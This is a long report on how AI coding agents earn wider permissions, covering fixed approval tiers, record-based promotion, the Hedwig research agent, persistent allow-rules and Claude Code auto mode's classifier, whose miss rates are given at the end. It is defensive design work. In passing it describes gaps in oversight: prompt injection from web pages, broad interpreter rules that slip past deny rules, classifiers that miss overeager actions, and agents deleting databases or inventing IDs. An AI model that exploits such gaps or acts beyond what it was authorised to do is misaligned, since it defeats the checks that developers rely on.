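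This objection defeats the analogy if the analogy means that a trusted agent deserves the same broad discretion as a trusted colleague. It doesn't defeat the statistical argument, because clinical trials provide evidence about a drug's effects even though a drug has no career to lose either. But an agent's record gives no reason to expect good judgment in situations that differ from those in the record. Permissions based on it should therefore be narrower than an employee's, and technical limits have to partly replace the professional duty that constrains people. Shajari gives the example of separation of duties, which a company can turn into a rule that someone else must approve certain actions.

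Evidence is also easier to collect about agents than about employees. A company can give the same agent the same task hundreds of times, and can combine records from many developers who use the same model. If 1,000 developers each check 100 actions in an eight-hour day, they produce 14,700 results in a little over an hour. But projects and users differ, so the combined record gives only an average, and a developer with an unusual project may face a much higher risk. A flaw in the model would also affect all its users at once.

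#### The model may already be good enough

Supervision wastes time if the agent was reliable from the start. This objection is especially relevant because Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. A developer who insists on 14,700 approvals could spend 41 hours confirming that the agent is reliable when the model's maker already had good reason to believe it was.

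The objection is weak for low-stakes work, because the model requires only a few minutes of supervision. For high-stakes work, the objection is a good argument for using existing evidence instead of starting every record at zero, but that evidence has to cover harm, not just success at programming tasks.

An agent can do useful work while it builds its record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method that Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars. The operator limits how much the cars drive at first, then extends their use in stages as safe driving increases confidence in the next stage. A coding agent could similarly start with full freedom over a disposable copy of a project.

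Feng and colleagues recognise that supervision can make the result worse when a task is too complex for the user to understand, because the user's interventions may introduce errors. In those cases, more approval would not produce better evidence, and the developer would need to judge the agent by testing the finished work.

#### Too many prompts drive people to bypass them all

A scheme that demands thousands of approvals may backfire, because many developers respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. Developers also avoid prompts by writing allow-rules. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

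If users respond this way, a strict scheme protects fewer people than intended. Evaluations should therefore weigh the mistakes a scheme stops among people who keep using it against the harm among those who give up on it. A modest scheme that most developers tolerate could prevent more losses than a demanding one that many turn off.

This is a strong objection to asking about every action until the agent has earned full autonomy, but a weaker one to letting it earn autonomy separately for each kind of action. The arithmetic that requires long records for dangerous actions also implies that many other prompts were never worthwhile. If one edit in 100 were harmful and each bad edit cost $10 to fix, a prompt that caught 13.6% of the bad edits would save about 1.4 cents on average and cost 28 cents. A developer could drop that prompt on the first day and keep the one before the agent deletes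 a database.

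## How can permissions be widened step by step?

A company can give a coding agent more freedom gradually in three main ways. It can fix in advance which kinds of action need approval, promote an agent when its measured record is good enough, or let software learn from each developer's approvals and refusals. Of the schemes described here, only those with fixed rules come with reports from real projects. The published tests of the other two designs used simulated developers or a model as judge, and none measured whether the scheme prevents losses.

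| | Fixed tiers | Measured record | Learning from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as evidence | The kind of action and what it affects | Graded work, test results, rejections and rule violations | The developer's approvals, refusals and corrections |
| Who widens permissions | An administrator, by changing the rules | Software, sometimes with a person's consent | Software, after each decision |
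| What narrows them | An administrator's change | A falling score or a violation | Refusals, corrections or a command from the developer |

### Fixed tiers by kind of action

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, one respondent wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action. Fixed permission tiers come close to this. Under the Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, agents can read without asking, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people.

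AWS recommends that fixed rules, not a language model, make the final decision on an action's tier. A model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could follow a hidden instruction to label a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS also says each grant should cover a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, rather than give standing permission for every operation of one type. This would exclude the rules many Claude Code users have written to let any Python program run.

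*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns a permission tier to each agent instead of each action. A read-only agent can search and review code, a "scribe" can write only in listed folders, a specialist can write code, and an operations agent can handle Git and deployment. If someone gives an agent a tool outside its tier, the installation fails and the agent never starts. But the operations tier relies partly on the model following instructions, because its Git agent has shell access and the ban on changing Git's configuration is only an instruction in its prompt.

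In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe fixed gates in daily use at MewDesign, the design software company where they work. Separate agents plan changes, write code, review it and release it for testing. A person approves the exact plan, then the exact version of the code that may go to the test environment, and controls every release to customers. If the code changes after approval, the approval no longer counts. This happened after a late change in one case, and the workflow also blocked reuse of the old test results.

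An audit of 26 work items found five pull requests that had reached the gate for test releases. Three went on to the test environment and two stopped before merging. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the gates caught anything that ordinary review would have missed. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the prohibitions are instructions to the agent, with no technical barrier to enforce them.

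Fixed permission tiers don't depend on the agent's record, so careless approvals can't loosen them. The drawback is that an agent that has made 1,000 good edits triggers the same prompts as a new one. Tiers can also be too coarse, since a build command that is harmless in one project may delete valuable files in another.

### Promotion by measured record

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design for companies' agents in general, not only coding agents. Every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests. Software then scores its last 50 actions from 0 to 100:

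score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

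An agent moves up a tier more slowly than it moves down. To enter a tier, it must score five points above the tier's lower limit and hold its score over the whole 50-action window. It drops a tier as soon as its score falls to the limit, its safety score falls below a separate minimum, or the software detects prompt injection. The five-point gap keeps an agent near a boundary from constantly switching tiers.

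The separate minimum for safety is essential. Without it, an agent with perfect scores in the other four categories could enter the top tier with a safety score of 80 and stay there until that score fell to about 55. AWS doesn't specify the minimum, so each company has to choose its own.

Human refusals also cap an agent's safety score, so if operators reject 30% of its proposed actions, the score can't exceed 70. This works only if the operators pay attention, since people who approve everything never trigger the cap. The software mixes test cases into a small share of the agent's work. These provide better evidence because the right behavior is known beforehand, so the result doesn't depend on operators reading the prompts.

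Fifty actions are too few to justify full access. By the rule of three, an agent that completes 50 actions without harm could still cause harm in about 6% of its actions. An agent on probation can only read, so its early record is little evidence of how it will behave once it can delete things. AWS reports no results from the scheme, and its post promotes the AWS products that would run it.

#### A separate record for each class of action

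Writing good drafts is not evidence that an agent can judge when to send them. In *Trust Graduation Protocol* (gomission.ai), the developers of an assistant for emails, posts and follow-up tasks therefore propose an open standard that keeps a separate record for each user, agent and class of action. Drafting an email and sending it outside the company are different classes, and developers can add others, such as `file.delete`. Only real decisions and outcomes, such as approvals, edits, rejections and rollbacks, count toward the record. The model's own confidence does not count, nor does success in another workspace.

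For each class, the software estimates how often the agent's work is acceptable. It begins as if it had already seen two successes and two failures, which statisticians write as a Beta(2, 2) prior. After *n* successes and no failures, the estimated success rate is:

(*n* + 2) / (*n* + 4)

The protocol requires more evidence until it has at least ten samples and the credible interval (the range that probably contains the true rate) is no wider than 35 percentage points. Ten successes in a row are just enough to meet both conditions, if the interval is the usual 95% one. The estimated success rate is then 86%, with an interval from 64% to 98%. An agent could therefore pass this check when a third of its future work might be unacceptable. That standard may be tolerable for drafts, but it is far too lenient for deleting files.

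An agent can't take actions with external effects, which include sending outside emails, publishing posts and moving money, unless the user explicitly grants permission, no matter how good its record is. The protocol's list of such actions doesn't include deleting local files, although a deletion can be just as hard to undo as an email. A version for coding agents would also need to require approval for irreversible actions.

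#### Grading the work separately from approving it

AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* describes a control system for agents that manage computing infrastructure, in which only engineers' grades count towards promotion, since approvals don't prove reliability. An on-call engineer may approve a change at 2 a.m. because the alert is real, even if the agent has misunderstood its cause. Another engineer can grade the agent's diagnosis later. This helps only if people do the grading, but an agent can't gain promotion through their neglect. At the lowest level, requests that nobody grades within seven days expire and count neither for nor against the agent.

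At that level, AIP never carries out the agent's requests. In a worked example, an agent asks for more machines whenever a cluster is overloaded. Engineers grade ten requests and find seven correct, two partly correct and one wrong. Partly correct answers count half, so the agent's accuracy is 80%, above the 70% needed for a first promotion. The agent may now act if a person approves each request.

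To act without approval, the agent needs 92% accuracy over its last 50 grades and at least 50 executed requests. An agent with 92% accuracy could still have been wrong four times in 50, so AIP also lets an administrator set a limit for each resource. In the example, which illustrates the rules and is not a trial, the agent qualifies after six months but still needs approval until the administrator raises the limit. When a later model update lowers its accuracy to 82%, AIP restores the approval requirement, but requests already under way continue.

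#### Who should be able to promote an agent?

In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent needs both good evidence and a person's recorded consent to move up a level in a skill, but software can demote it without anyone's approval. It makes sense to be stricter about promotion because a mistake there could lead to the loss of a database, whereas an unnecessary demotion only adds some prompts.

Their promotion formula is flawed, though, because it requires the agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. An agent that needed no corrections in either period can never qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. The formula also sets a fixed maximum correction rate, which would be enough without this condition. Their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts for each setup and a model as judge, measured output quality and did not test whether agents deserved their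 promotions.

Evidence for widening permissions can come from checking an agent's claims about its work, as well as from people's decisions. In *Soei*, an agent may edit files without approval at each step only if every claim it makes about its work is either verified or openly flagged. The reviewer then looks only at unverified or disputed claims. This uses the reviewer's time better than asking about every edit, but it covers only what the agent reports.

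An agent's track record also depends on the tests and independent checks around it. Pack, drawing on experience at Salesforce and conversations with nearly 100 developers, writes in *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve* that autonomy is "earned by the system", which includes those checks. If a company removes them to save time, it can no longer rely on the record they helped produce.

#### A limit that no record can raise

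Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, object that a good record doesn't show that an agent can resist prompt injection. The same session that benefits from a promotion also often produces the test results and task histories that support it. They would let good performance widen an agent's permissions only within a limit that the user sets at the start. If *B* is the set of effects the user has allowed, and the software proposes permissions *P*, the agent actually gets:

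permissions = *P* ∩ *B*

This is the part of *P* inside *B*. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't cause protected effects outside this limit if a monitor the agent can't alter checks every such action and correctly identifies what the action could do. As a related precaution, the design in *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) lets agents read the files that store their trust levels but not change the levels.

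The proof offers no protection inside *B*. A developer should therefore choose the limit as if an attacker already controlled the agent, and leave out the production database unless they could accept its deletion.

### Hedwig: learning from each developer's decisions

The rules above treat every developer alike, but developers differ in how much they want to check. In May 2026, Shukla and colleagues presented Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks based on how its user responds. Four of the five authors are at the University of Washington, and the fifth is listed at Amazon, which also supported the research with an award.

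An initial survey covered 21 engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their understanding of their own code, and 10 about security flaws. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. These answers support having the agent ask less often, but fixed rules could also provide check-ins at milestones.

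#### How Hedwig decides whether to ask

Hedwig first checks an action against hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to the folder with production settings. The program enforces these constraints itself, and no number of approvals can override them.

If the constraints leave the decision open, a logistic regression scores the action. This is a statistical model that combines several features into a number between 0 and 1. Hedwig uses 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much other code it could affect, earlier approvals and refusals, past test failures, and how confident the language model is. In standard notation, the score is:

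score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃

Each *x* is a feature, each *w* is the weight that Hedwig gives it, and *b* is a constant. The initial weights come from the researchers' assumptions. After each decision, Hedwig adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent, which in its usual form is:

new *w* = old *w* + *η* × (*y* − score) × *x*

Here *y* is 1 if the developer approved and 0 if they refused, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. An unexpected decision therefore changes the weights more than an expected one. Hedwig keeps separate weights for each project and never shows them to the language model.

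| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Runs the action silently and lists it in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Runs the action and flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

The middle range is surprisingly permissive. The regression predicts approval, so a score of 0.25 roughly means the developer would refuse three times out of four, yet Hedwig would still run the action and report it afterwards. That may be acceptable for an edit that Git can reverse, but for a deleted database the report would come too late. Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account, so developers would have to protect anything irreplaceable with hard constraints.

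#### From a prompt to silent approval and back

Suppose the agent tries to edit a file of utility functions. The first edit scores 0.15 (the scores in this example are invented), so Hedwig stops, explains why and asks for approval. The developer approves this edit and the next few, and each approval adds to the file's history and adjusts the weights. When a later edit scores 0.60, Hedwig runs it and flags it. Once such edits score above 0.90, Hedwig runs them without flagging them. Shukla and colleagues give a similar example, in which five approvals on a utility file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions.

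Trust can also fall. Suppose the agent starts changing the API, the part of the code that other programs use. These edits are riskier, so their scores drop below 0.20 and Hedwig requests approval again. If the developer refuses three of them, the refusals count against similar edits in future. The developer can also withdraw trust directly, with a single command that makes Hedwig request approval for every API change without erasing anything else it has learned.

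Hedwig collects less evidence about actions it already trusts. Once edits run silently, the developer answers fewer questions about them, so Hedwig has to rely more on corrections and failed tests. A harmful edit that nobody notices would not reduce trust. Inattentive approvals are another weakness, which Hedwig tries to limit by recording how carefully the developer reviews changes.

In a demonstration with three simulated developers, Hedwig learned to give more weight to the model's own confidence for all three, with the largest increase for the developer who approved almost everything. This is a further concern because an agent that is confidently wrong about which folder it is deleting would be more likely to be allowed to proceed.

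Some weights also moved in an unexpected direction. According to Shukla and colleagues, a positive shift makes approval more likely. Yet the weight for risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer, who refused such changes, and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Overlap between the features may explain this, but a developer who inspects the weights could easily misread them.

#### A test with 11 edits

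Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that together required 11 write operations. They gave Hedwig 20 simulated decisions from either a cautious or a permissive developer and repeated them three times. Claude Code received the same preferences as written rules in its instruction file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged which operations each developer would have wanted to approve. It chose four for the cautious developer, all of them additions or changes to functions that other code uses, and none for the permissive one.

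| System | Check-ins for the cautious developer | Required check-ins caught | Check-ins for the permissive developer, all unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written rules | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code without rules | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes to functions' inputs, although its rules told it to. Hedwig asked in all four cases that required it, but it also interrupted the cautious developer unnecessarily twice and the permissive one four times. Shukla and colleagues consider the extra interruptions worthwhile because each takes about two seconds. That estimate leaves out the time a developer needs to concentrate again.

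The comparison tests enforcement more than learning, because Hedwig's program enforced its checks, while Claude Code's rules were instructions that its model could overlook. The researchers did not count Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and they acknowledge that a hook could have enforced the rules. A fixed rule that always asks before changes to public functions might have done as well as Hedwig.

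Learning made little difference to the number of interruptions. Hedwig interrupted the cautious developer six times and the permissive one four times, even though their histories were very different. Part of the reduction may come from a fixed rule that relaxes some checks once a developer has approved at least 90% of actions.

Because all 11 operations were routine edits, the test measured whether Hedwig asked when a simulated developer would want it to, not whether it prevented damage. Each setup ran only once. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and have not yet run a user study.

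#### Learning people's mistakes

Even a system that predicts a developer's decisions perfectly can be unsafe. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), a study from ETH Zurich, compared language models' decisions with 14,682 permission decisions by smartphone users. Giving a model a user's privacy preferences made it agree with that user more often. But following those preferences strictly could lead to less safe decisions, because users tend to allow too much. A coding agent that learns from developers who approve nearly every command could likewise approve unsafe actions.

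*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) suggests automating only the decisions that a model can predict with high confidence and asking the user about the rest. Hedwig instead runs actions when its prediction is uncertain, and asks only when the user is likely to refuse. Asking more often would make it safer but would bring back prompts it was designed to avoid.

### PegasusAI Studio: no promotion without evidence

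*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents run on shared machines, where a mistake could waste other people's resources as well as the user's. The system has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it carries out some actions itself and asks before riskier ones. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

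The operators have not moved any class of action to autopilot. Writes outside the user's project folders still need approval because changes to the agent's settings or the terminal's startup files could alter what the agent is permitted to do. Submitting a workflow needs approval even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

Agents could, for example, be given wider permission to resubmit a workflow after a repair. An agent did this successfully in a project that reconstructed the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87. Two runs had failed because some required software was missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the software and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

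Thareja and colleagues want evidence of reliability before they drop the approval. To collect it, Studio records for each failed run whether the user asked the agent for help and whether a later run succeeded. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. But when they wrote the paper, they had no feedback data to evaluate, and most users were the system's developers or collaborators who already knew the software.

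Their caution is reasonable, but the planned measurements would miss some problems. A successful second run shows that the agent fixed the workflow, but the agent may also have overwritten data, wasted computing time or made unintended changes elsewhere. The operators would need to check for these too before moving resubmission to autopilot.

### Fewer prompts or less harm?

Fewer prompts alone don't show that a scheme works, since full autonomy removes them all. The projects at MewDesign and PegasusAI Studio involved real work, but both kept human approval for the most consequential actions, so they offer no evidence about what happens after an agent has earned permission to take those actions alone.

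A useful trial would randomly assign developers to fixed tiers or an adaptive scheme and follow them for several months. Serious losses may be too rare to compare directly, so the trial would insert fake dangerous requests and measure how many each scheme stopped. It would also check the finished work for damage that nobody had noticed. The trial should continue through at least one model update, because a scheme that promotes agents well might still be slow to demote one that has become worse.

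Until such results exist, companies have the strongest case for adaptive permissions where mistakes are visible and easy to reverse, such as edits in a separate copy of a project. An error in the promotion rule would then require some repair work. If a company also applied the untested rule to deletions, releases and access to passwords, an error could cause a loss it might not be able to undo.

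## How long should granted trust last?

When a developer approves `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests, the approval could cover that one run, the rest of the session, every later session, or every project on the machine. If it covers only one run, the agent asks again each time until the developer turns prompts off. An approval that lasts too long lets the agent keep running a command that the developer may have approved in a hurry.

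Users of GitLab's coding agent, Duo, lose all their approvals when a session ends, according to GitLab's planning document *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*. The company argues that asking again about tools people have deliberately trusted adds friction "without any security benefit". That goes a little too far, because asking again gives people a chance to correct a careless answer, though Anthropic's experiment suggests that few would use it. GitLab planned to let users save approvals in a file, then paused the work.

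In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes giving Claude Code more than 80 narrow allow-rules and spending a week adjusting their punctuation. Prompts kept appearing, often for several commands chained on one line, so the developer replaced the narrow rules with a broad one.

Approvals can also cover far more than the user meant. In GitHub's example, a user lets Copilot CLI run `rm ./this-file.txt` and approves `rm` for the rest of the session. The agent can then delete nearly everything in the folder with `rm -rf ./*` without asking. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a user chose "don't ask again" for a PowerShell command, and Claude Code saved a rule that covered any command run through PowerShell.

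### Four dimensions of trust persistence

| Dimension | Narrow | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | This exact command | Commands that begin the same way | Any shell command |
| Place | One file | One project | Every project on the machine |
| Time | Once | This session | Until someone removes the permission |
| Model | The model in use at the time | Its later versions | Any model |

A tight limit on one dimension can make up for a loose limit on another. Letting an agent run any command for one session in a disposable container may be safer than letting it run one deployment command forever.

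Some products let users set the scope and duration of an approval separately. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, users of the code editor VS Code can approve an exact command, commands with a given prefix or all commands, and can make the approval last for the session, for the project or permanently.

OpenAI's *Rules* lists the fields of a saved Codex rule, which include the command, the decision and an optional reason, but no model or expiry date. The permission guides for Claude Code, Copilot CLI and VS Code don't describe limiting saved approvals by model or expiry date either. Permission given to one model therefore carries over to whichever model the user selects next.

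### Where products keep a "yes"

| Product | What a saved approval covers | How to inspect or revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A shell command pattern, throughout one repository | `/permissions` lists each rule and the file it comes from |
| Copilot CLI | A tool in one repository, or a web domain in all sessions | `/reset-allowed-tools` clears tool approvals for the session and the current project |
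| Codex CLI | A command prefix, in every project | The user edits a rules file |
| VS Code | A command, website, file or folder, in later sessions on the same machine | One menu command lists saved approvals and another clears them all |

The same click has different effects in each product. Claude Code stores approval for a shell command with the repository, the project folder that Git tracks, so the approval doesn't apply to other projects. Permission to edit files expires when the session ends. When a user approves a chain of commands, Anthropic says Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five.

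Codex writes the rule to a file in the user's home folder, where it applies to every project. An allow-rule there also lets the command run outside the sandbox. A single approval can therefore remove both the prompt and the sandbox for that command in every project.

Tools also differ in how users revoke permissions. In Claude Code, removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call, even mid-task. Codex reads its rules at startup. GitHub says users have to edit the file that stores Copilot CLI's saved approvals to clear them for a project other than the current one. All of these methods depend on the user remembering that the permission exists.

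### Trust in a folder

Agents also ask users whether they trust the folder they are opening. This question concerns the files more than the agent, because a downloaded project can contain scripts that run automatically and settings that grant permissions.

Claude Code ignores a project's allow-rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. Accepting the dialog extends trust to the whole repository, except any separate repositories inside it. If the user starts Claude Code in their home folder, the trust lasts only for that session.

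Copilot CLI lets users trust a folder for one session or permanently. GitHub recommends the permanent option only if the location will "always be a safe place" for the agent, which is hard to know in advance. A safe folder can become unsafe when a colleague adds outside code that contains hostile instructions. It would be safer to ask the user again whenever an update changes the files that grant permissions or start programs.

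### Allow-rules that permit almost anything

By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written allow-rules, and these were often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which are programs such as Python and Node.js that run scripts.

The wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of all users had a very broad one. Either way, many people had permanently given up most of manual mode's protection, possibly without realising it.

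The share of users with a rule, 49.5%, was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Because the rules don't expire, this share tends to rise even if each person writes new ones no more often than before, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming less careful.

A rule that allows an interpreter is broad because the interpreter will run any program it receives. If a developer allows any `python` command so that the agent can process some data, the agent can also run a script that deletes a folder, reads saved passwords or sends files to a website. It doesn't need permission to create the script, since Python accepts a program typed directly into the command. A deny rule for `rm` won't prevent the deletion, because it happens inside Python.

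Rules can be narrow, like the examples in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* that let the agent view and list pull requests, or inspect a computing cluster, but not change either. But even a narrow rule can later permit something new. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration specifies, so an agent that can edit the configuration can change what the approved command does.

When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside rules that allow any shell command, rules that allow interpreters, and several similar ones, because automatic review would achieve little if these rules let commands skip it. It keeps narrow rules such as `npm test`. Anthropic described this filtering as best-effort. Before version 2.1.236, for example, the filter missed rules for a monitoring tool that also runs shell commands.

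The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches back to manual mode to supervise a delicate task may therefore find that the agent can run any Python program without asking.

### What should end or narrow a permission?

| What changes | What products do today | What would go further |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | Session approvals end with the session | Expiry dates for saved rules |
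| Project | Claude Code and Copilot CLI keep saved tool approvals within one repository | The same limit in Codex |
| Model | No documented reset of saved rules | A new trial period or certificate |
| Tool | No documented reset of saved rules | Fresh approval when the tool changes |
| Outside text | Claude Code's auto mode rechecks approved network addresses | Suspending risky allow-rules as well |
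| Error | Claude Code's auto mode and Kiro return to prompts after repeated blocks | Removing the rule that allowed a harmful action |

#### Time

Unix-like systems have long put a time limit on administrator rights. After typing a password for `sudo`, which runs a command with those rights, a user can typically keep using `sudo` for 5 or 15 minutes without retyping the password. `sudo -k` ends this period early.

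A short time limit is useful when someone else might sit down at an unattended computer, but less useful against an agent, which can do a lot of damage in minutes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Each use of `sudo` also normally restarts the limit, so an agent that used it every few minutes could keep its rights all night. An agent's rights should expire a fixed time after approval, or when the task ends.

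Longer limits would deal with forgotten permissions without taking much of developers' time. Reviewing 40 saved rules once a month, at ten seconds each, would take a developer less than seven minutes. Developers might renew the rules by reflex, so it would make sense to let the riskiest ones expire by default.

#### A new model

A newer model may be more careful than the old one, but it may also make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues' proposal would presumably require a new autonomy certificate for it, whereas AIP's scheme would restrict it only after its graded accuracy fell.

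Claude Code checks the model before it offers auto mode. According to the September documentation, auto mode on Anthropic's own service required Opus 4.6 or later, Sonnet 4.6 or later, or a Fable model. This rule excludes older models, but because it says "or later," new ones qualify regardless of how much experience the user has with them.

Starting from zero with every release would waste useful evidence. One compromise is to count the old model's record at a discount. If an action requires *n* clean results, the old model has *m*, and the developer gives each old result a weight of *k* between 0 and 1, the new model still needs:

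*n* − *k* × *m*

For an action that could cause a $1,000 loss, the simple model of when prompts are worthwhile required 1,470 clean results (*n*). If the old AI model had 2,000 clean results and the developer counted each as a quarter of a result for the new one, the new one would start with 500 and need another 970, or about 2.7 hours of answering prompts. For a $10 loss, those 500 would already cover the 15 required. Permission for reversible edits with small potential losses could therefore carry over, while permission for actions with large potential losses would have to be earned again.

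Setting the weight takes judgment, though running both models on the same tasks would help. The larger obstacle is that an allow-rule stores the developer's decision without the evidence behind it. A rule for `npm test` looks the same whether the developer has approved the command once or a thousand times, so it provides no track record to discount.

#### A changed tool

Many agents can use tools from MCP servers, separate programs that connect them to services such as a browser or GitHub. In Claude Code, a single rule can allow every tool from one server. The rule matches by name, so it also covers tools the server's developer adds later, and it still applies if an existing tool starts doing something different. Listing tools individually excludes later additions, but guarding against changes to an existing tool would require Claude Code to detect the change and prompt the user again.

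#### Outside text

Prompt injection is a reason to reduce trust as soon as an agent reads something from an unknown source. Claude Code does this in one situation. When auto mode approves a network connection from a sandboxed command, it reuses the approval only until new content enters the conversation, then checks the address again. The user's own narrow allow-rules still apply.

Auto mode also trusts the places where a project sends its code only if they were already set up when the session began. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.200 also trusted destinations added during the session, which could have included one suggested by a malicious web page.

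Another approach is to separate permission to contact a site from permission to use what it returns. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes this for VS Code's older local agent, which the company plans to remove in February 2027. A user can allow requests to a site permanently and still review each response before the agent reads it.

#### Errors

Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, so a careless approval can immediately end the closer supervision.

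Kiro similarly goes back to prompting the user after three consecutive steps with a blocked action. In an example published by Giri and Raina, the reviewer flags an attempt to read an Amazon cloud credentials file, and the prompt offers both "Allow once" and "Create allow rule". A warning about credentials is a poor time to offer the second option, a permanent exception, because Kiro applies its rules before automatic review and later matching requests would skip the reviewer.

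### Hedwig's project memory

Hedwig, the research agent that learns from its user's approvals and refusals, keeps what it learns separate for each repository. Shukla and colleagues demonstrate this with two sessions on a small Python project, starting with 14 invented decisions in memory. In the first session, the agent asks to read three files, and the developer approves and chooses to have it remember the permission.

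In the second session, the agent reads the files it needs without asking. Hedwig displays a note that it is reusing earlier access, based on six approvals and no refusals. It still asks before changing the files, because permission to read them doesn't include permission to write. The note is useful because it reminds the developer of an old decision when it takes effect.

The developer can then withdraw trust for a single topic, such as changes to the API. This is more precise than clearing all of a project's approvals, and easier than finding every command that could change the API. But it works only if Hedwig identifies which changes affect the API.

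Hedwig doesn't give recent approvals more weight when it infers that a developer wants fewer interruptions. Shukla and colleagues suggest adding this weighting so that the agent can adapt when a developer becomes more cautious.

The Hedwig paper describes no reset for when a developer switches models, although Hedwig learns to give more weight to the current model's stated confidence. If the new model were more confident but no more accurate, Hedwig could start approving more actions silently. It could avoid this by resetting that weight whenever the model changes, while keeping what it has learned about the developer and the project.

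## Can an automatic reviewer or a sandbox take the place of earned trust?

An automatic reviewer or a sandbox can take the place of earned trust for much everyday coding work. Both protect the developer as soon as the agent starts work, before it has a track record. Automatic reviewers stop most obviously dangerous commands, but they often approve actions that break a limit nobody has stated. Sandboxes enforce limits, but somebody has to choose them, and strict ones block legitimate work.

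### How auto mode judges an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a pull request. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, each action the agent proposes goes through these steps:

1. The program applies the user's own rules, apart from the very broad allow-rules that auto mode sets aside.
2. It lets through actions that only read or search, and edits to most files inside the project folder, which the developer can check later in version control.
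3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. An approved action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

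After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for and is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. Asking the agent to clean up a pull request therefore shouldn't authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to fix it.

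The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving these out keeps the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps hostile text on web pages away from the classifier. It also means the classifier can't always check the facts. If the agent cancels job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. A separate probe scans tool output for hidden instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

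Auto mode also needs some setup. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already connected to that folder. Anthropic says auto mode blocks writes to a team's cloud storage, for example, until someone adds the storage to the settings.

The default rules can change too. When Willison examined them in March 2026, they blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch. By late November, Anthropic listed such pushes as allowed, subject to checks on their content. Developers who want to approve these pushes themselves have to write an ask rule, and those who relied on the old block may not know it was removed.

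### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic published its first test results in March 2026. The tests used harmless actions from its employees' ordinary work, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and data leaks, which were synthetic.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
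|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

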